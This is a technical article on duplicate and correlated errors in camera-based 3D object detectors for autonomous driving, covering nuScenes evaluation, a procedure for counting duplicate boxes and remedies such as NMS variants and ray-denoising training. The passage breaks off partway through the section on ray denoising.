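# Duplicate detections and correlated errors in camera-based 3D object detectors, and their effect on driving safety

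## What a camera-based 3D detector reports and how a vehicle uses it

A camera-based 3D object detector is a machine-learning model that takes images from a vehicle's cameras and outputs a list of objects around the vehicle, each as a box with a position in metres. Self-driving vehicles and some driver-assistance systems use such a list to plan steering and braking. Cameras are cheap and capture colour and fine detail, which helps a model distinguish a cyclist from a traffic cone, but they do not measure distance. All points on a camera ray, the straight line from the camera's optical centre through a pixel, appear at that same pixel, so the model has to infer how far along the ray an object is. It can use the object's apparent size, its surroundings and its movement between frames. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures distance directly but costs considerably more.

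Suppose a vehicle drives along a city street at 10 metres per second. A car has stopped in its lane 30 metres ahead, a row of parked cars lines the right-hand kerb, and a pedestrian waits to cross. The vehicle has the same cameras as nuScenes, a public driving dataset that researchers routinely use to test camera-based detectors. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes two small electric cars, driven in Boston and Singapore, with six cameras each. Together the six cameras cover the full circle around the car, and each takes 12 images a second. The front and side cameras each have a 70-degree view, and neighbouring ones point 55 degrees apart, so their images overlap by 15 degrees and one car can appear in both.

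The 3D detector computes a single list of detected objects from the six images, in coordinates centred on the vehicle. The entry for the stopped car might give the class "car", a centre 30.2 metres ahead and 0.4 metres to the left, a length, width and height, a heading, a velocity close to zero, and a confidence score of 0.83. On nuScenes, an entry also has an attribute, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Its detection task covers ten classes: car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, pedestrian, motorcycle, bicycle, barrier and traffic cone.

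Each box has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which ranks it by the model's estimate of how likely it is to be correct but need not be a true probability. A detector typically computes hundreds of candidate boxes per frame, while an average labelled frame of nuScenes contains about 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles, so engineers set a confidence threshold and the software drops every box below it. Raising the threshold removes more false boxes but also loses more real objects. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, measured the effect on a system that finds objects in camera images and takes their distances from lidar. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the number of boxes on the nuScenes validation scenes from 143,012 to 277,291. The system found more of the small objects with the lowest confidence scores, and its accuracy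 score rose noticeably for pedestrians but hardly at all for cars. However, those scenes contain only about 122,000 objects that count in the evaluation, so more than half of the boxes at the lower threshold cannot correspond to any of them. Much of this surplus barely affects a benchmark result, because the extra boxes rank last by score, but a planner that receives the boxes without their scores treats each one as a real object.

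Next, a tracker links the boxes over time. In a common design, it predicts each known object's new position from its estimated velocity, pairs that position with the nearest new box, and updates the object's history. An unpaired box may start a new track, often only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames. A track ends when it receives no box for a while. The detector's 24 separate boxes for the stopped car are now one object that has stood still for two seconds. Caesar and colleagues score trackers partly on the longest gap in a track, arguing that many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

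The planner uses the tracked objects and a map of the lanes and road edges to compute a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 25 metres from this speed, so the plan should slow the vehicle almost at once for the car ahead. It should also keep some distance from the parked cars and allow for the pedestrian stepping out. Some research systems leave out the tracker. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) passes the boxes and a map straight to a learned planner, which returns a trajectory. With or without a tracker, the planner receives no images and can check the list of objects only against the map and any tracks.

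### Three kinds of detector

*DETR3D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a sparse set of queries, which are learned vectors that the model uses to look for one object each. From each query, a small network computes a point in space as a first guess at an object's centre. The detector projects this point into all six camera images, using the cameras' known positions and lenses, and adds the image features found there to the query. The queries then exchange information through self-attention, which updates each query based on all the others. After six rounds of this, each query yields one box and class, or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, and the remaining queries are penalised for reporting anything. The model should therefore learn to report each object once, so DETR3D does without non-maximum suppression (NMS), the filter other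 detectors use to delete boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box too much.

DETR3D processes one moment at a time, which makes speed hard to estimate. StreamPETR, introduced by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection*, carries queries over from frame to frame. After each frame it stores the 256 highest-scoring queries, with their positions, velocities and times, in a memory that holds four frames. For the next frame it corrects the stored positions for the vehicle's own motion and then runs 900 queries, of which 644 are new and 256 come from the previous frame. All 900 use the memory as well as the new images, so the car's position a moment ago, 31 metres ahead, strongly guides where the detector looks now. However, the memory selects queries by score alone, so it also stores false boxes that have high scores.

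Bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors first build a picture of the scene from above and then look for objects in it. *BEVDet* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the ground around the vehicle into a grid, with cells 0.8 metres wide by default. For each location in an image, a network estimates how likely each distance between 1 and 60 metres is and spreads the image features along the camera ray accordingly. The model then pools the features above each cell into that cell, and a detection head predicts boxes from the grid. This head tends to produce several boxes for one object, so BEVDet needs NMS to remove the duplicates. In *BEVFormer* (2022), each cell instead has its own query, which gathers features from the camera images and from the previous moment's grid. According to *RayFusion* (2025), this means the model doesn't have to estimate depth explicitly.

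### Matching boxes to real objects

Checking whether a box is right requires a rule for matching it to a real object. In the nuScenes dataset, annotators drew 3D boxes by hand on two frames per second, across 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. The evaluation takes the detector's boxes one class at a time, from the highest score down. It matches each box to the nearest object of the same class that has not already been matched, provided that their centres lie within a set distance on the ground plane. It repeats this with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

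A box paired with a real object is a true positive. A box that matches no object, or only one already paired with another box, is a false positive. A real object not paired with any box is a false negative.

Suppose the detector places the stopped car at 33 metres instead of 30 and reports no other car in the lane. At the 4-metre distance this is one true positive. At 0.5, 1 and 2 metres the box matches nothing, which makes it a false positive, and the car has no box, which makes it a false negative. A single mistake about distance thus counts as an invented car and a missed car at once. (The vehicle, for its part, would still brake, if perhaps a little late.)

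Earlier benchmarks such as KITTI matched boxes by overlap instead. Caesar and colleagues rejected that rule because a pedestrian or bicycle covers so little ground that a small position error leaves no overlap. Under it, the detectors they compared scored zero on both classes and so could not be ranked. Matching by centre distance penalises camera detectors less for their typical error, which is one of position. However, the dataset's annotators kept any object hit by at least one lidar or radar point. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) points out that this penalises camera-only detectors for objects that no camera could see, which account for a few of their false negatives.

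Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. nuScenes computes this area only where precision and recall both exceed 10%, then rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the ten classes and the four matching distances.

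mAP ignores how well a matched box fits. For that, nuScenes takes the true positives at the 2-metre distance and measures five average errors:

- translation (ATE): the distance between the centres, in metres
- scale (ASE): 1 minus the overlap of the two boxes after aligning their centres and headings
- orientation (AOE): the difference in heading, in radians
- velocity (AVE): in metres per second
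- attribute (AAE): 1 minus the share of correct attributes

An "m" before each abbreviation stands for the mean over classes. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines them with mAP:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + (1 − min(1, mATE)) + (1 − min(1, mASE)) + (1 − min(1, mAOE)) + (1 − min(1, mAVE)) + (1 − min(1, mAAE))]

Half of the score depends on finding objects and half on measuring them well. On the test scenes, DETR3D has an mAP of 0.412, which contributes 0.206. Its five errors, in the order above, are 0.641, 0.255, 0.394, 0.845 and 0.133. They contribute another 0.273, which makes an NDS of 0.479. Velocity accounts for less than 0.02 of that total. The min(1, …) caps each error at 1, so a detector loses nothing further once its average velocity error exceeds one metre per second.

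### How the designs compare, and which lead in 2026

The StreamPETR paper compares all three kinds on the test scenes, using the same image backbone (the network that extracts features from the pictures) for each. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, serves as a reference.

| Detector | Kind | mAP | NDS | Position error, mATE (m) | Velocity error, mAVE (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | sparse queries | 0.412 | 0.479 | 0.641 | 0.845 |
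| BEVFormer | BEV grid | 0.481 | 0.569 | 0.582 | 0.378 |
| StreamPETR | queries over time | 0.550 | 0.636 | 0.479 | 0.241 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 0.603 | 0.673 | 0.262 | 0.288 |

StreamPETR leads DETR3D by 0.157 in NDS, and 0.060 of that comes from better velocity estimates, as expected from a model with a memory. Its average position error is still nearly twice that of the lidar detector, and that average excludes every box more than 2 metres from its object.

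Three years later, detectors that combine queries with image backbones trained on 3D geometry are at or near the top of the research tables. *Foundation4D* (2026) reports the best result in its camera-only comparison on the validation scenes, with 0.609 mAP and 0.665 NDS. The runner-up, GeoUP, combines a backbone first trained to reconstruct 3D scenes with a query-based detector in the style of the earlier RayDN. RayDN reached only 0.499 mAP with a general-purpose backbone of the same class, so backbone size does not explain the lead. Another query-based detector, *CAM3DNet* (2026), scored 0.571 mAP and 0.641 NDS, but it was evaluated on the test scenes and should not be ranked against the other two.

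Full grids now look inefficient. The detector in *Bi-Level Routing and Sparse Spatial Attention based Multi-View BEV 3D Object Detection* (2026) samples the images only around sparse 3D anchors. It processes 22 frames a second, compared with 15 for BEVFormer, and its mAP is 0.036 higher than that of BEVFormer's single-frame version. StreamPETR still performs well, reaching 0.521 mAP with a larger backbone in the *Foundation4D* comparison. Its errors remain relevant because NVIDIA's *streampetr* service still offers the model to developers of autonomous vehicles in 2026.

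### Two patterns in the errors

Both mAP and NDS average over a detector's errors as if they were separate events. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that the errors of modern detectors are related in two ways that simple error models leave out.

A duplicate detection is an extra box for an object that the detector has already reported. For the stopped car, alone in its lane at 30 metres, the detector might list three cars at 24, 30 and 37 metres, all on the camera ray through the same spot in the image. The three boxes largely overlap from the driver's seat and could pass for one car, but the planner works with a view from above, where they form a queue. Hanselmann and colleagues call such copies at several depths characteristic of camera-based detectors. They probably arise because a camera doesn't measure distance.

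Correlated errors are errors that tend to occur together, or in the same direction, across objects, frames or sensors. For example, a detector might report eight cars parked along the kerb as all turned 15 degrees towards the lane, as though they were about to pull out. The part of the error common to all eight is the shared error. The average orientation error ignores direction, so it would be the same if the detector had turned four of the cars 15 degrees one way and four the other.

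## Why one object is reported several times, and how to count the extra boxes

The copies of the stopped car at 24 and 37 metres arise because a small object nearby and a larger one farther away can produce the same image.

### One image, many distances

Engineers usually model a camera as a pinhole: light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through the optical centre to the image. A point x metres to the side of the camera's axis, y metres below it and d metres ahead appears at pixel (u, v), where

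u = f × x/d + c_u

v = f × y/d + c_v

Here f is the focal length in pixels and (c_u, c_v) is the centre of the image. The pixel position depends on distance only through the ratios x/d and y/d. If x, y and d all grow by the same factor, the point moves along its camera ray and still projects to the same pixel.

An object of height H at distance d therefore covers about f × H/d pixels. The front camera in nuScenes has a focal length of about 1,266 pixels. A car 1.5 metres tall at 30 metres covers 1,266 × 1.5/30 ≈ 63 pixels, and so does a car 1.65 metres tall at 33 metres.

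Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *OBMO*, worked out what this means for a detector with a single camera. A car at 50 metres looks the same as one a tenth larger at 55 metres, and a car a tenth larger than average is still ordinary, so size does not rule out the greater distance. The relative error in distance equals the relative error in size. At 100 metres, misjudging a car's height by 3 centimetres (2%) shifts its estimated distance by 2 metres. For the stopped car at 30 metres the shift would be 0.6 metres, but real cars differ by far more than 2%. The average car is 1.53 metres tall in the KITTI dataset and 1.73 metres in nuScenes, and that difference is enough to shift the estimate from 30 metres to 34.

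A second clue to a car's distance is where its wheels touch the road in the image. With a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the wheels of a car at 30 metres appear 63 pixels below the horizon, and those of a car at 33 metres appear 58 pixels below it. The difference is just under 6 pixels, or about 2.5 after the software shrinks the image from 1,600 to 704 pixels wide, a common input size. If braking tilts the camera by a quarter of a degree, the wheels shift by about as much, along with every other object in the frame.

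Huang and colleagues also tested how wide a range of distances a detector should treat as plausible. During training they gave each object extra labels, moved 4% and 8% nearer and farther along the camera ray. The extra labels raised bird's-eye-view average precision on KITTI's cars of moderate difficulty from 20.7% to 22.8%. Adding a third, wider pair reduced the gain. For the stopped car at 30 metres, 8% either way gives a range of 27.6 to 32.4 metres. The copies at 24 and 37 metres lie well outside that range, and ambiguity alone would not explain why the detector reports three boxes instead of a single box at the wrong distance.

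### Why several queries claim the same car

DETR3D projects a point from each query into the images and reads the features there. Three queries on the ray through the stopped car might be 24 metres ahead and 0.32 metres to the left, 30 metres ahead and 0.40 to the left, and 37 metres ahead and 0.49 to the left. All three project to a spot 17 pixels left of the image centre, where the features come from the car and support "car" about equally well at each distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Depth into Transformer-based 3D Object Detection*, trace duplicates to this cause in DETR3D, BEVFormer and PETR, the single-frame predecessor of StreamPETR. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Ray Denoising*, give the same explanation for StreamPETR. StreamPETR attaches a code for 3D position to each image feature, but without a depth for the pixel, that code can describe only the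 direction of the ray.

The queries differ in their starting points and learned vectors, and BEVFormer also samples at learned offsets around the projected point. Training rewards only one query per object, and self-attention can help determine which one. Duplicates probably remain because training pairs each object with the query whose box fits best, which depends on the object's true distance. If the detector cannot distinguish 24 metres from 30 or 37, the safest output is a middling score for each query. The planner then receives one, two or three boxes for the same car, depending on the confidence threshold.

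BEVDet can also report one car several times, but for a different reason. It spreads image features along the ray according to its depth estimate. If that estimate is uncertain, car-like features end up in several grid cells, and the detection head can report a car in more than one of them.

How much estimated depth helps depends on its accuracy. *CRAB* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) discusses a variant of BEVFormer that weights image features by estimated depth, so that queries on the same ray no longer read identical features. The variant still predicted several instances of one object because the depth estimates came from the same ambiguous images, so *CRAB* adds radar. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu et al., 2026) combines cameras with lidar but still reports duplicate detections of construction workers, which come from candidate boxes that project onto the same part of an image.

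These copies are not rare. Liu and colleagues gained 5.4 points of mAP by deleting StreamPETR's false positives on the rays of real objects. Zhang and colleagues show BEVFormer reporting strings of boxes along camera rays, but they drew every box that scored above 0.1, a lower threshold than a planner would normally use.

Copies may also tend to lie behind the real object, though the evidence is weak. Liu and colleagues trained StreamPETR to reject false boxes placed along the ray. On nuScenes, placing most of them behind the object gave 41.9% mAP, against at most 41.5% when most were in front. The best setting on the Argoverse 2 dataset also placed most of them behind the object, but one such setting did worse than one with most in front, so I would not base a filter on this pattern.

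### Copies with other causes

Hanselmann and colleagues list duplicates with different classes as well as duplicates at different depths. Many detectors score each class independently, so one query can score 0.5 for "truck" and 0.4 for "bus". If the software keeps the highest-scoring query-class pairs, rather than only the best class for each query, it can output the same box twice. Detectors with a separate output head for each group of classes have a similar problem. The lidar detector in *Structure Aware and Class Balanced 3D Object Detection on nuScenes Dataset* (2022) puts trucks and buses in different groups, so it needs an extra round of NMS across groups to remove overlapping boxes.

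Other pairs of classes may be worse than truck and bus. Deniz and Koçyiğit measured how often their image model outlined an object but gave it only a wrong label. This happened to 1.7% of buses, 9.7% of trailers and 19.2% of construction vehicles. In two of their examples, the model outlined a trailer twice, once as a "truck" with a score of 0.95 and once as a "trailer" with a lower score.

Many benchmarks, including nuScenes, score each class separately, so they do little to discourage such copies. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), on roadside lidar, adds them deliberately. About a tenth of the labelled cars in its validation data had a matching box only under "van", "bus" or "truck". The system therefore reports each van, bus or truck a second time as a car, with the score cut by 30% for vans and 70% for buses and trucks. This raised the test AP for cars by 0.034. A planner that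 ignored the scores would treat each copy as a second vehicle inside the first.

A system that searches each camera image separately can detect the same car twice where two views overlap. *siaNMS* (Cortés, Beltrán and colleagues, 2020) detected cars in each nuScenes image and estimated their 3D boxes from lidar. In the overlap regions, car AP rose from 37.9% with all copies kept to 49.0% when a second network recognised the same car in neighbouring images and merged the two detections. Removing copies explains only part of this gain, because merging also gave each car more lidar points and so a better box. Ordinary NMS can fail to remove these copies because each camera may see only one end of the car, leaving the two boxes poorly aligned.

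In the DETR3D paper, Wang and colleagues counted 18,147 objects in the nuScenes validation scenes whose centres are visible to more than one camera, 9.7% of the total. DETR3D combines all six images before reporting any objects, which removes this cause of duplicates. But its mAP on those objects was 0.231, against 0.229 for the better version of FCOS3D, which searches each image separately and then applies NMS. Any reduction in duplicates does not show in these scores.

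**Memory of earlier frames** may cause duplicates. StreamPETR runs old queries alongside new ones, so one of each can start near the stopped car. Newer designs, such as *ExQuery* (2026), still combine old and new queries. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *PQR3D* that inaccurate queries can carry over and affect later frames. Neither paper counts the resulting duplicates, so this cause is plausible but unmeasured. An easy check is to log whether each box came from an old or a new query, then count the duplicate pairs that contain one of each.

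### A counting procedure

The aim is to separate duplicates from other false positives, since the remedies differ. The procedure needs recorded frames with labelled objects.

1. **Fix the confidence threshold** at the value the planner uses, because the number of surplus boxes depends on it, and keep only boxes within the planner's range.

2. **Match boxes to objects** by the nuScenes rule, class by class, within 2 metres. Use every labelled object, including those the benchmark leaves out. Of the 134,565 objects within range in the validation scenes, nuScenes drops about 9% because no lidar or radar point hit them. It also evaluates only 10 of its 23 labelled classes and leaves out police vehicles, for example. A correct box on any of these would otherwise look like an error.

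3. **Set aside misplaced and misnamed objects.** If a leftover box lies on the ray of an object that has no box yet, or in the same place under another class, pair the two. The detector has made a mistake, but it has reported the object once. Long vehicles often end up here: a trailer averages 12 metres, and a box centred on its visible end can miss the true centre by several metres.

4. **Sort each remaining box** by comparing it with the objects that already have one. Apply these tests in order and stop at the first that fits:
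   - *Same place, another class:* the box is on the object but has a different class.
   - *Same ray:* seen from the camera, the box is in nearly the same direction as the object, at a similar or moderately different distance.
   - *Camera overlap:* two cameras see the object, and the box is close to it but off the ray.
   - *No object nearby:* none of the above.

The first three groups are duplicates. For a detector that processes each image separately, the overlap test should come before the ray test, or many overlap copies will be miscounted as same-ray copies.

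No standard limits exist for these tests, so the values below are starting points. The same-place radii come from Deniz and Koçyiğit, who use them to remove duplicates. They keep the radius small for pedestrians because two people can stand closer together than two cars can park.

| Limit | Starting value | Risk if too small | Risk if too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching distance | 2 m | Badly placed boxes count as unmatched | A box takes a neighbour's object |
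| Same-place radius | 2 m for vehicles, 1 m for barriers, 0.5 m for others | Class copies land in another group | Real neighbours count as copies |
| Angle at the camera | 2° | Copies of wide, close vehicles are missed | Objects side by side count as copies |
| Distance along the ray | 25% of the object's distance | Far-off copies count as inventions | Inventions and hidden objects count as copies |
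| Overlap radius | 4 m | Copies of partly visible cars are missed | Nearby inventions count as copies |

A fixed angle spans a greater width the farther away the object is. Two degrees is 0.35 metres at 10 metres but 1.75 metres at 50, about half a lane. An alternative is to project both boxes into the image and require them to overlap, which adapts to the size of the object. Deniz and Koçyiğit use an overlap of at least a quarter of the combined area to link their own boxes with those of a lidar detector. Accepting this overlap as an alternative to a 2-metre distance limit raised the share of linked boxes from 16% to 22%, because the boxes' errors lie mostly along the line of sight. Angles must be measured from the camera. If they are measured from the origin of the vehicle's coordinates and the camera sits a metre away from it, the angle to an object 10 metres away can be off by almost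 6 degrees.

Some invented boxes will fall on a real object's ray by chance. The validation scenes average about 22 objects within range per frame, so with a margin of 2 degrees on each side, their rays could cover up to 88 of the 360 degrees around the vehicle. Sorting the leftover boxes again using the objects of an unrelated frame gives an estimate of how many matches occur by chance. If this same-ray count is similar to the original one, the limits are too loose to separate duplicates from chance matches.

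### A frame with ten objects and fourteen boxes

The frame below is an invented example. Bearings are in degrees, with negative values to the left. All cameras share one position to simplify the arithmetic. The planner's threshold is 0.3.

| Real object | Reported boxes (score) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, 30 m, 0° | Car, 30.2 m, 0° (0.83) | Match |
| | Car, 24 m, 0° (0.46) | Duplicate: same ray |
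| Car hidden behind it, 37 m, 0° | Car, 36.6 m, 0° (0.41) | Match |
| Parked car, 12 m, 17° | Car, 12.2 m, 17° (0.88) | Match |
| Parked car, 18 m, 11° | Car, 18.3 m, 11° (0.79) | Match |
| Parked car, 24 m, 8° | Car, 25 m, 8° (0.64) | Match |
| Pedestrian, 20 m, −12° | Pedestrian, 20.6 m, −12° (0.58) | Match |
| Oncoming bus, 40 m, −6° | Bus, 40.9 m, −6° (0.62) | Match |
| | Truck, 41.1 m, −6° (0.38) | Duplicate: another class |
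| Car in the next lane, 9 m, −28° | Car, 9.2 m, −28° (0.71) | Match |
| | Car, 10 m, −40° (0.35) | Duplicate: camera overlap |
| Bicycle behind, 15 m, 170° | Bicycle, 15.4 m, 170° (0.52) | Match |
| Car in a side street, 45 m, 20° | Car, 41.5 m, 20° (0.37) | Misplaced |
| None | Pedestrian, 16 m, 60° (0.33) | No object nearby |

Step 2 matches nine boxes, which leaves five unmatched boxes and one unmatched object, the car in the side street. Step 3 pairs that car with the box 3.5 metres short of it on the same ray.

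Four boxes remain for step 4. The truck box is 1.1 metres from the centre of the bus, so it is a class copy. The car box at 24 metres has the same bearing as the stopped car and is 20% nearer, so it is a same-ray copy. The second box for the car in the next lane is 12 degrees off that car's ray but only 2.2 metres from its centre, in a region that both the front and front-left cameras cover. The last box has no object near it and may be a signpost.

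At the 2-metre distance, nuScenes would record five false positives and one false negative. Sorting the false positives gives three duplicates, one car detected once but in the wrong place, and one invention. This breakdown depends on the limits. If the distance limit along the ray were 15% instead of 25%, the box at 24 metres would count as an invention, leaving two duplicates.

### When the copy is a real car

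The box at 36.6 metres matches the hidden car only because an annotator labelled that car. Without the label, step 4 would compare the box with the stopped car instead. The box has the same bearing as the stopped car and is 22% farther away, so step 4 would count it as a same-ray copy, raising the number of duplicates from three to four. A filter that used the same rule would delete the box even though it marks a real car.

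This arrangement is not rare. In Deniz and Koçyiğit's breakdown of the validation scenes, 19% of the labelled objects are at most 40% visible to the cameras. Beyond 30 metres, their system placed a box within 4 metres of only a third of such objects, compared with 68% of those at least 80% visible. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that when two objects share a ray, their detector often misses the rear one or places it badly. Boxes for hidden objects therefore tend to look like copies, because they are on the ray of a nearer object and may well be poorly placed.

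A copy in front of the object is easier to recognise than one behind it. A real car at 24 metres would block the view of the stopped car at 30, so if the stopped car is in plain sight, the nearer box must be false. Same-ray boxes in front of the object are worth counting separately from those behind it, because the count in front is fairly reliable, while the count behind has to be checked against the images or neighbouring frames.

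The procedure can also make the opposite mistake. If a copy of the stopped car happens to land on the hidden car, the procedure will record a match for a car that the detector missed. It is impossible to tell from a single frame whether this has happened, but it is sometimes possible once the vehicle has moved. After the vehicle has driven 10 metres forward, the stopped car is 20 metres away and the hidden car 27. A box that belongs to the hidden car should now be at about 27 metres, while a copy that stays 22% farther away than the stopped car would be at 24.4.

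## Removing duplicates without deleting real objects

Raising the confidence threshold is the first thing to try, because it takes no extra computing time and works on every type of duplicate, provided the copies score low. It can also delete real objects. In the ten-object frame, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 removes the bus's second label, the extra car from the camera overlap and the nonexistent pedestrian, but also the only box for the car in the side street. The false copy of the stopped car at 24 metres remains, with a score of 0.46. Any threshold high enough to remove it also removes the box for the real car hidden behind it, which scores 0.41. At 0.47, all eight remaining boxes are correct, but two of the ten objects have no box.

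### Deleting boxes that overlap

NMS uses position as well as score. It usually handles one class at a time:

1. Sort the boxes by score and keep the highest.
2. Measure how much each remaining box overlaps the one just kept.
3. Delete every box whose overlap exceeds a set limit.
4. Move to the next surviving box and repeat until none is left.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For two boxes of the same size and heading on the ground plane, with length L and one shifted lengthwise by s metres, it is

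IoU = (L − s)/(L + s) if s is less than L, and 0 otherwise.

For a car 4.5 metres long, shifting the box along the car's length by 1 metre gives an IoU of 0.64, 2 metres gives 0.38 and 3 metres gives 0.20. With a limit of 0.3, NMS deletes copies up to 2.4 metres away. Two boxes 5 metres apart do not overlap, so NMS keeps both at any limit. This applies to the copies of the stopped car, which are 6 and 7 metres from it. For a car seen from the side, the ray runs across its width, so with a limit of 0.3 NMS keeps a copy that is more than about 1 metre nearer or farther.

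NMS also misses duplicates with different class labels when it runs on each class separately, because it never compares a bus box with a truck box. Running it across all classes removes these duplicates. A 7-metre truck box inside an 11-metre bus box has an IoU of about 0.55 with it, well above the limit, while a pedestrian standing against the bus has almost no overlap with it and is kept. However, NMS keeps whichever label scores higher. Deniz and Koçyiğit's model reported a trailer a second time as a truck, with a score of 0.95, and that wrong label would survive.

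*BEVFormer v2* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses two rounds of NMS to remove copies from neighbouring cameras. The detector first proposes boxes from each image separately. Within each image, it applies NMS with a limit of 0.75 and keeps the best 100 boxes. It then projects the boxes from all cameras onto the ground plane, where a second round with a limit of 0.3 removes duplicate boxes that two cameras proposed for the same object. This works if the two boxes land close together. In the ten-object frame, the extra box for the car in the next lane is 2.1 metres to the side of the correct one, more than a car's width, so the second round would keep it.

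NMS can also delete the more accurate of two boxes, because it keeps the one with the higher score. *DEYO* (2022) examined this on YOLOv5x, a detector for ordinary 2D images. When the overlap limit was raised, NMS deleted fewer boxes, and the accuracy that the detector's boxes could have reached increased.

### Enlarging small objects first

NMS can fail to remove a duplicate of a small object even when the duplicate is only one BEVDet grid cell away. Two pedestrian boxes 0.7 metres square, for example, do not overlap if their centres are 0.8 metres apart. Huang and colleagues therefore added Scale-NMS to BEVDet. It multiplies the size of each box by a factor for its class, then runs ordinary NMS on the enlarged boxes. If the factor were 3, the two pedestrian boxes would be 2.1 metres wide with an IoU of 0.45, and NMS would delete the lower-scoring one.

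On the nuScenes validation scenes, Scale-NMS raised BEVDet's mAP from 29.5% to 31.2%. Average precision rose from 29.7% to 34.5% for pedestrians and from 42.5% to 50.0% for traffic cones, but did not change for cars. Pedestrians and traffic cones account for about 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain in mAP. Circular-NMS, which deletes weaker boxes whose centres lie within a set distance, reached only 29.8% mAP. Some of the gain from Scale-NMS may not carry over to other roads, since Huang and colleagues chose the scaling factors by searching on the same validation scenes.

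Scale-NMS takes almost no compute, but it cannot distinguish a duplicate from a second real object nearby. Two people walking 0.8 metres apart produce the same pair of boxes as one person reported twice, and the filter deletes one of them. Using it to remove same-ray copies of cars would make this problem much worse. To catch a copy 6 metres away at an overlap limit of 0.3, the scaling factor for cars would have to be about 2.5, and the filter would then also delete every car queuing 6 metres behind another.

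### Training one query per object

A 2019 survey, *Recent Advances in Deep Learning for Object Detection*, recounts an early diagnosis of duplicates: training rewards a detector for several high scores per object instead of one. One-to-one matching, which pairs each object with a single query, changes that reward. It comes from DETR, the 2D detector whose design DETR3D extends to three dimensions. As *MDS-DETR* (2026) sets out, an algorithm looks for the assignment σ of queries to real objects with the lowest total cost, and training then minimises

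L = Σ_i [L_cls(s_i, s̄_σ(i)) + L_box(b_i, b̄_σ(i))]

Here s_i and b_i are the class scores and box from query i, and the barred symbols are the labels of the object assigned to it. L_cls penalises wrong scores and L_box penalises wrong boxes. The target for every query without an assigned object is "background", so training penalises a second query for detecting the same car even if its box is perfect. In principle, the model can therefore learn to avoid duplicates without NMS.

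In 2D images, training a detector with one-to-one matching between objects and queries largely prevents duplicates. In *Towards Data-Efficient Detection Transformers* (2022), adding non-maximum suppression (NMS) to a detector trained this way hardly changed its accuracy. The detector did need NMS when training matched each object to more than one query.

However, one-to-one matching gives the model only one positive example per object, which slows learning. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) returned to matching by overlap, followed by NMS, and reported better accuracy and faster training than with one-to-one matching. *Relation DETR* (2024) combines the two kinds of matching by adding a second set of queries, used only during training, with several matched to each object. Similar queries also make it hard for the matching to settle, according to *What Are Expected Queries in End-to-End Object Detection?*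 (2022), which proposes applying NMS across classes to the queries before each stage.

DETR's training does not remove the extra boxes. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) found that the model's leftover queries still produce accurate boxes around the object, but with near-zero confidence. These duplicates remain in the output below the confidence threshold, so an engineer who lowers the threshold to find more pedestrians may bring them back.

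In 3D, the scores are the weak point in removing duplicates, because queries on the same ray read the same features. Suppose that in training images that look like the one of the stopped car, the car is 24 metres away in a quarter of cases, 30 in half and 37 in a quarter. A standard classification loss is then lowest when the three queries at those distances score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Liu and colleagues note that focal loss, which concentrates training on the model's worst mistakes, does not resolve same-ray duplicates.

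Duplicates have remained a problem through several generations of detector design. MDS-DETR adds a separate duplicate suppressor to a DETR-type detector. In the FOMO-3D paper, Yang and colleagues leave a better way of removing duplicates to future work, even though their detector has lidar. In *Control Your Queries*, Wu, Wang and Rottmann (2026) start queries from camera detections, radar detections and learned positions, which puts several queries around one object. They use this overlap by having the three kinds of query exchange information, but the more queries start near a car, the more of them training has to suppress.

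### Training against false boxes on the ray

If ordinary training offers too few examples of a car at the wrong distance, one can supply them. Zhang and colleagues did so with a depth-aware negative suppression loss. During training they draw a line from the camera to each labelled object and sample the detector's bird's-eye-view features along it, at the true position and at several wrong distances. DETR3D and PETR have no full grid of such features, so there the method creates extra queries at the required points. The loss is

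L_DNS = Σ_c BCE(H(f_p), y_c) + Σ_i Σ_c BCE(H(f_i), 0)

where f_p is the feature at the true position, f_i are those at wrong distances, H computes a score for each class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. BCE, binary cross-entropy, grows as a score departs from its target. For the stopped car, the loss pushes the "car" score up at 30 metres and pushes the scores of all ten classes down at, say, 24 and 37.

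The test on BEVFormer used three positive and three negative samples per object. All versions already had a module that feeds estimated depth into the queries. The detector reached 42.0% mAP without negative samples, 42.3% with negatives at random places, and 42.8% with negatives along the ray. The average position error fell from 0.663 to 0.633 metres. These gains are real but small, and the only evidence that duplicates in particular became rarer is pictures.

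Ray Denoising, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2024, applies the same idea to queries. StreamPETR already trains with denoising queries, which start at slightly wrong positions around a labelled object and have to recover the correct box. Ray Denoising adds queries that are wrong only in distance. For an object at depth d, the depth of the i-th extra query is

d_i = d + β_i × k × (w + h + l)/6

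where w, h and l are the object's width, height and length, k sets the radius, and β_i is a random number between −1 and 1. The query keeps the object's pixel position, so it lies exactly on the ray. The query closest to the object's centre must report the object, and the others must report nothing. A mask stops the detector's normal queries from reading the answer off these extra ones.

To choose β, the method draws a number x between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution and sets β = 2x − 1. The density is

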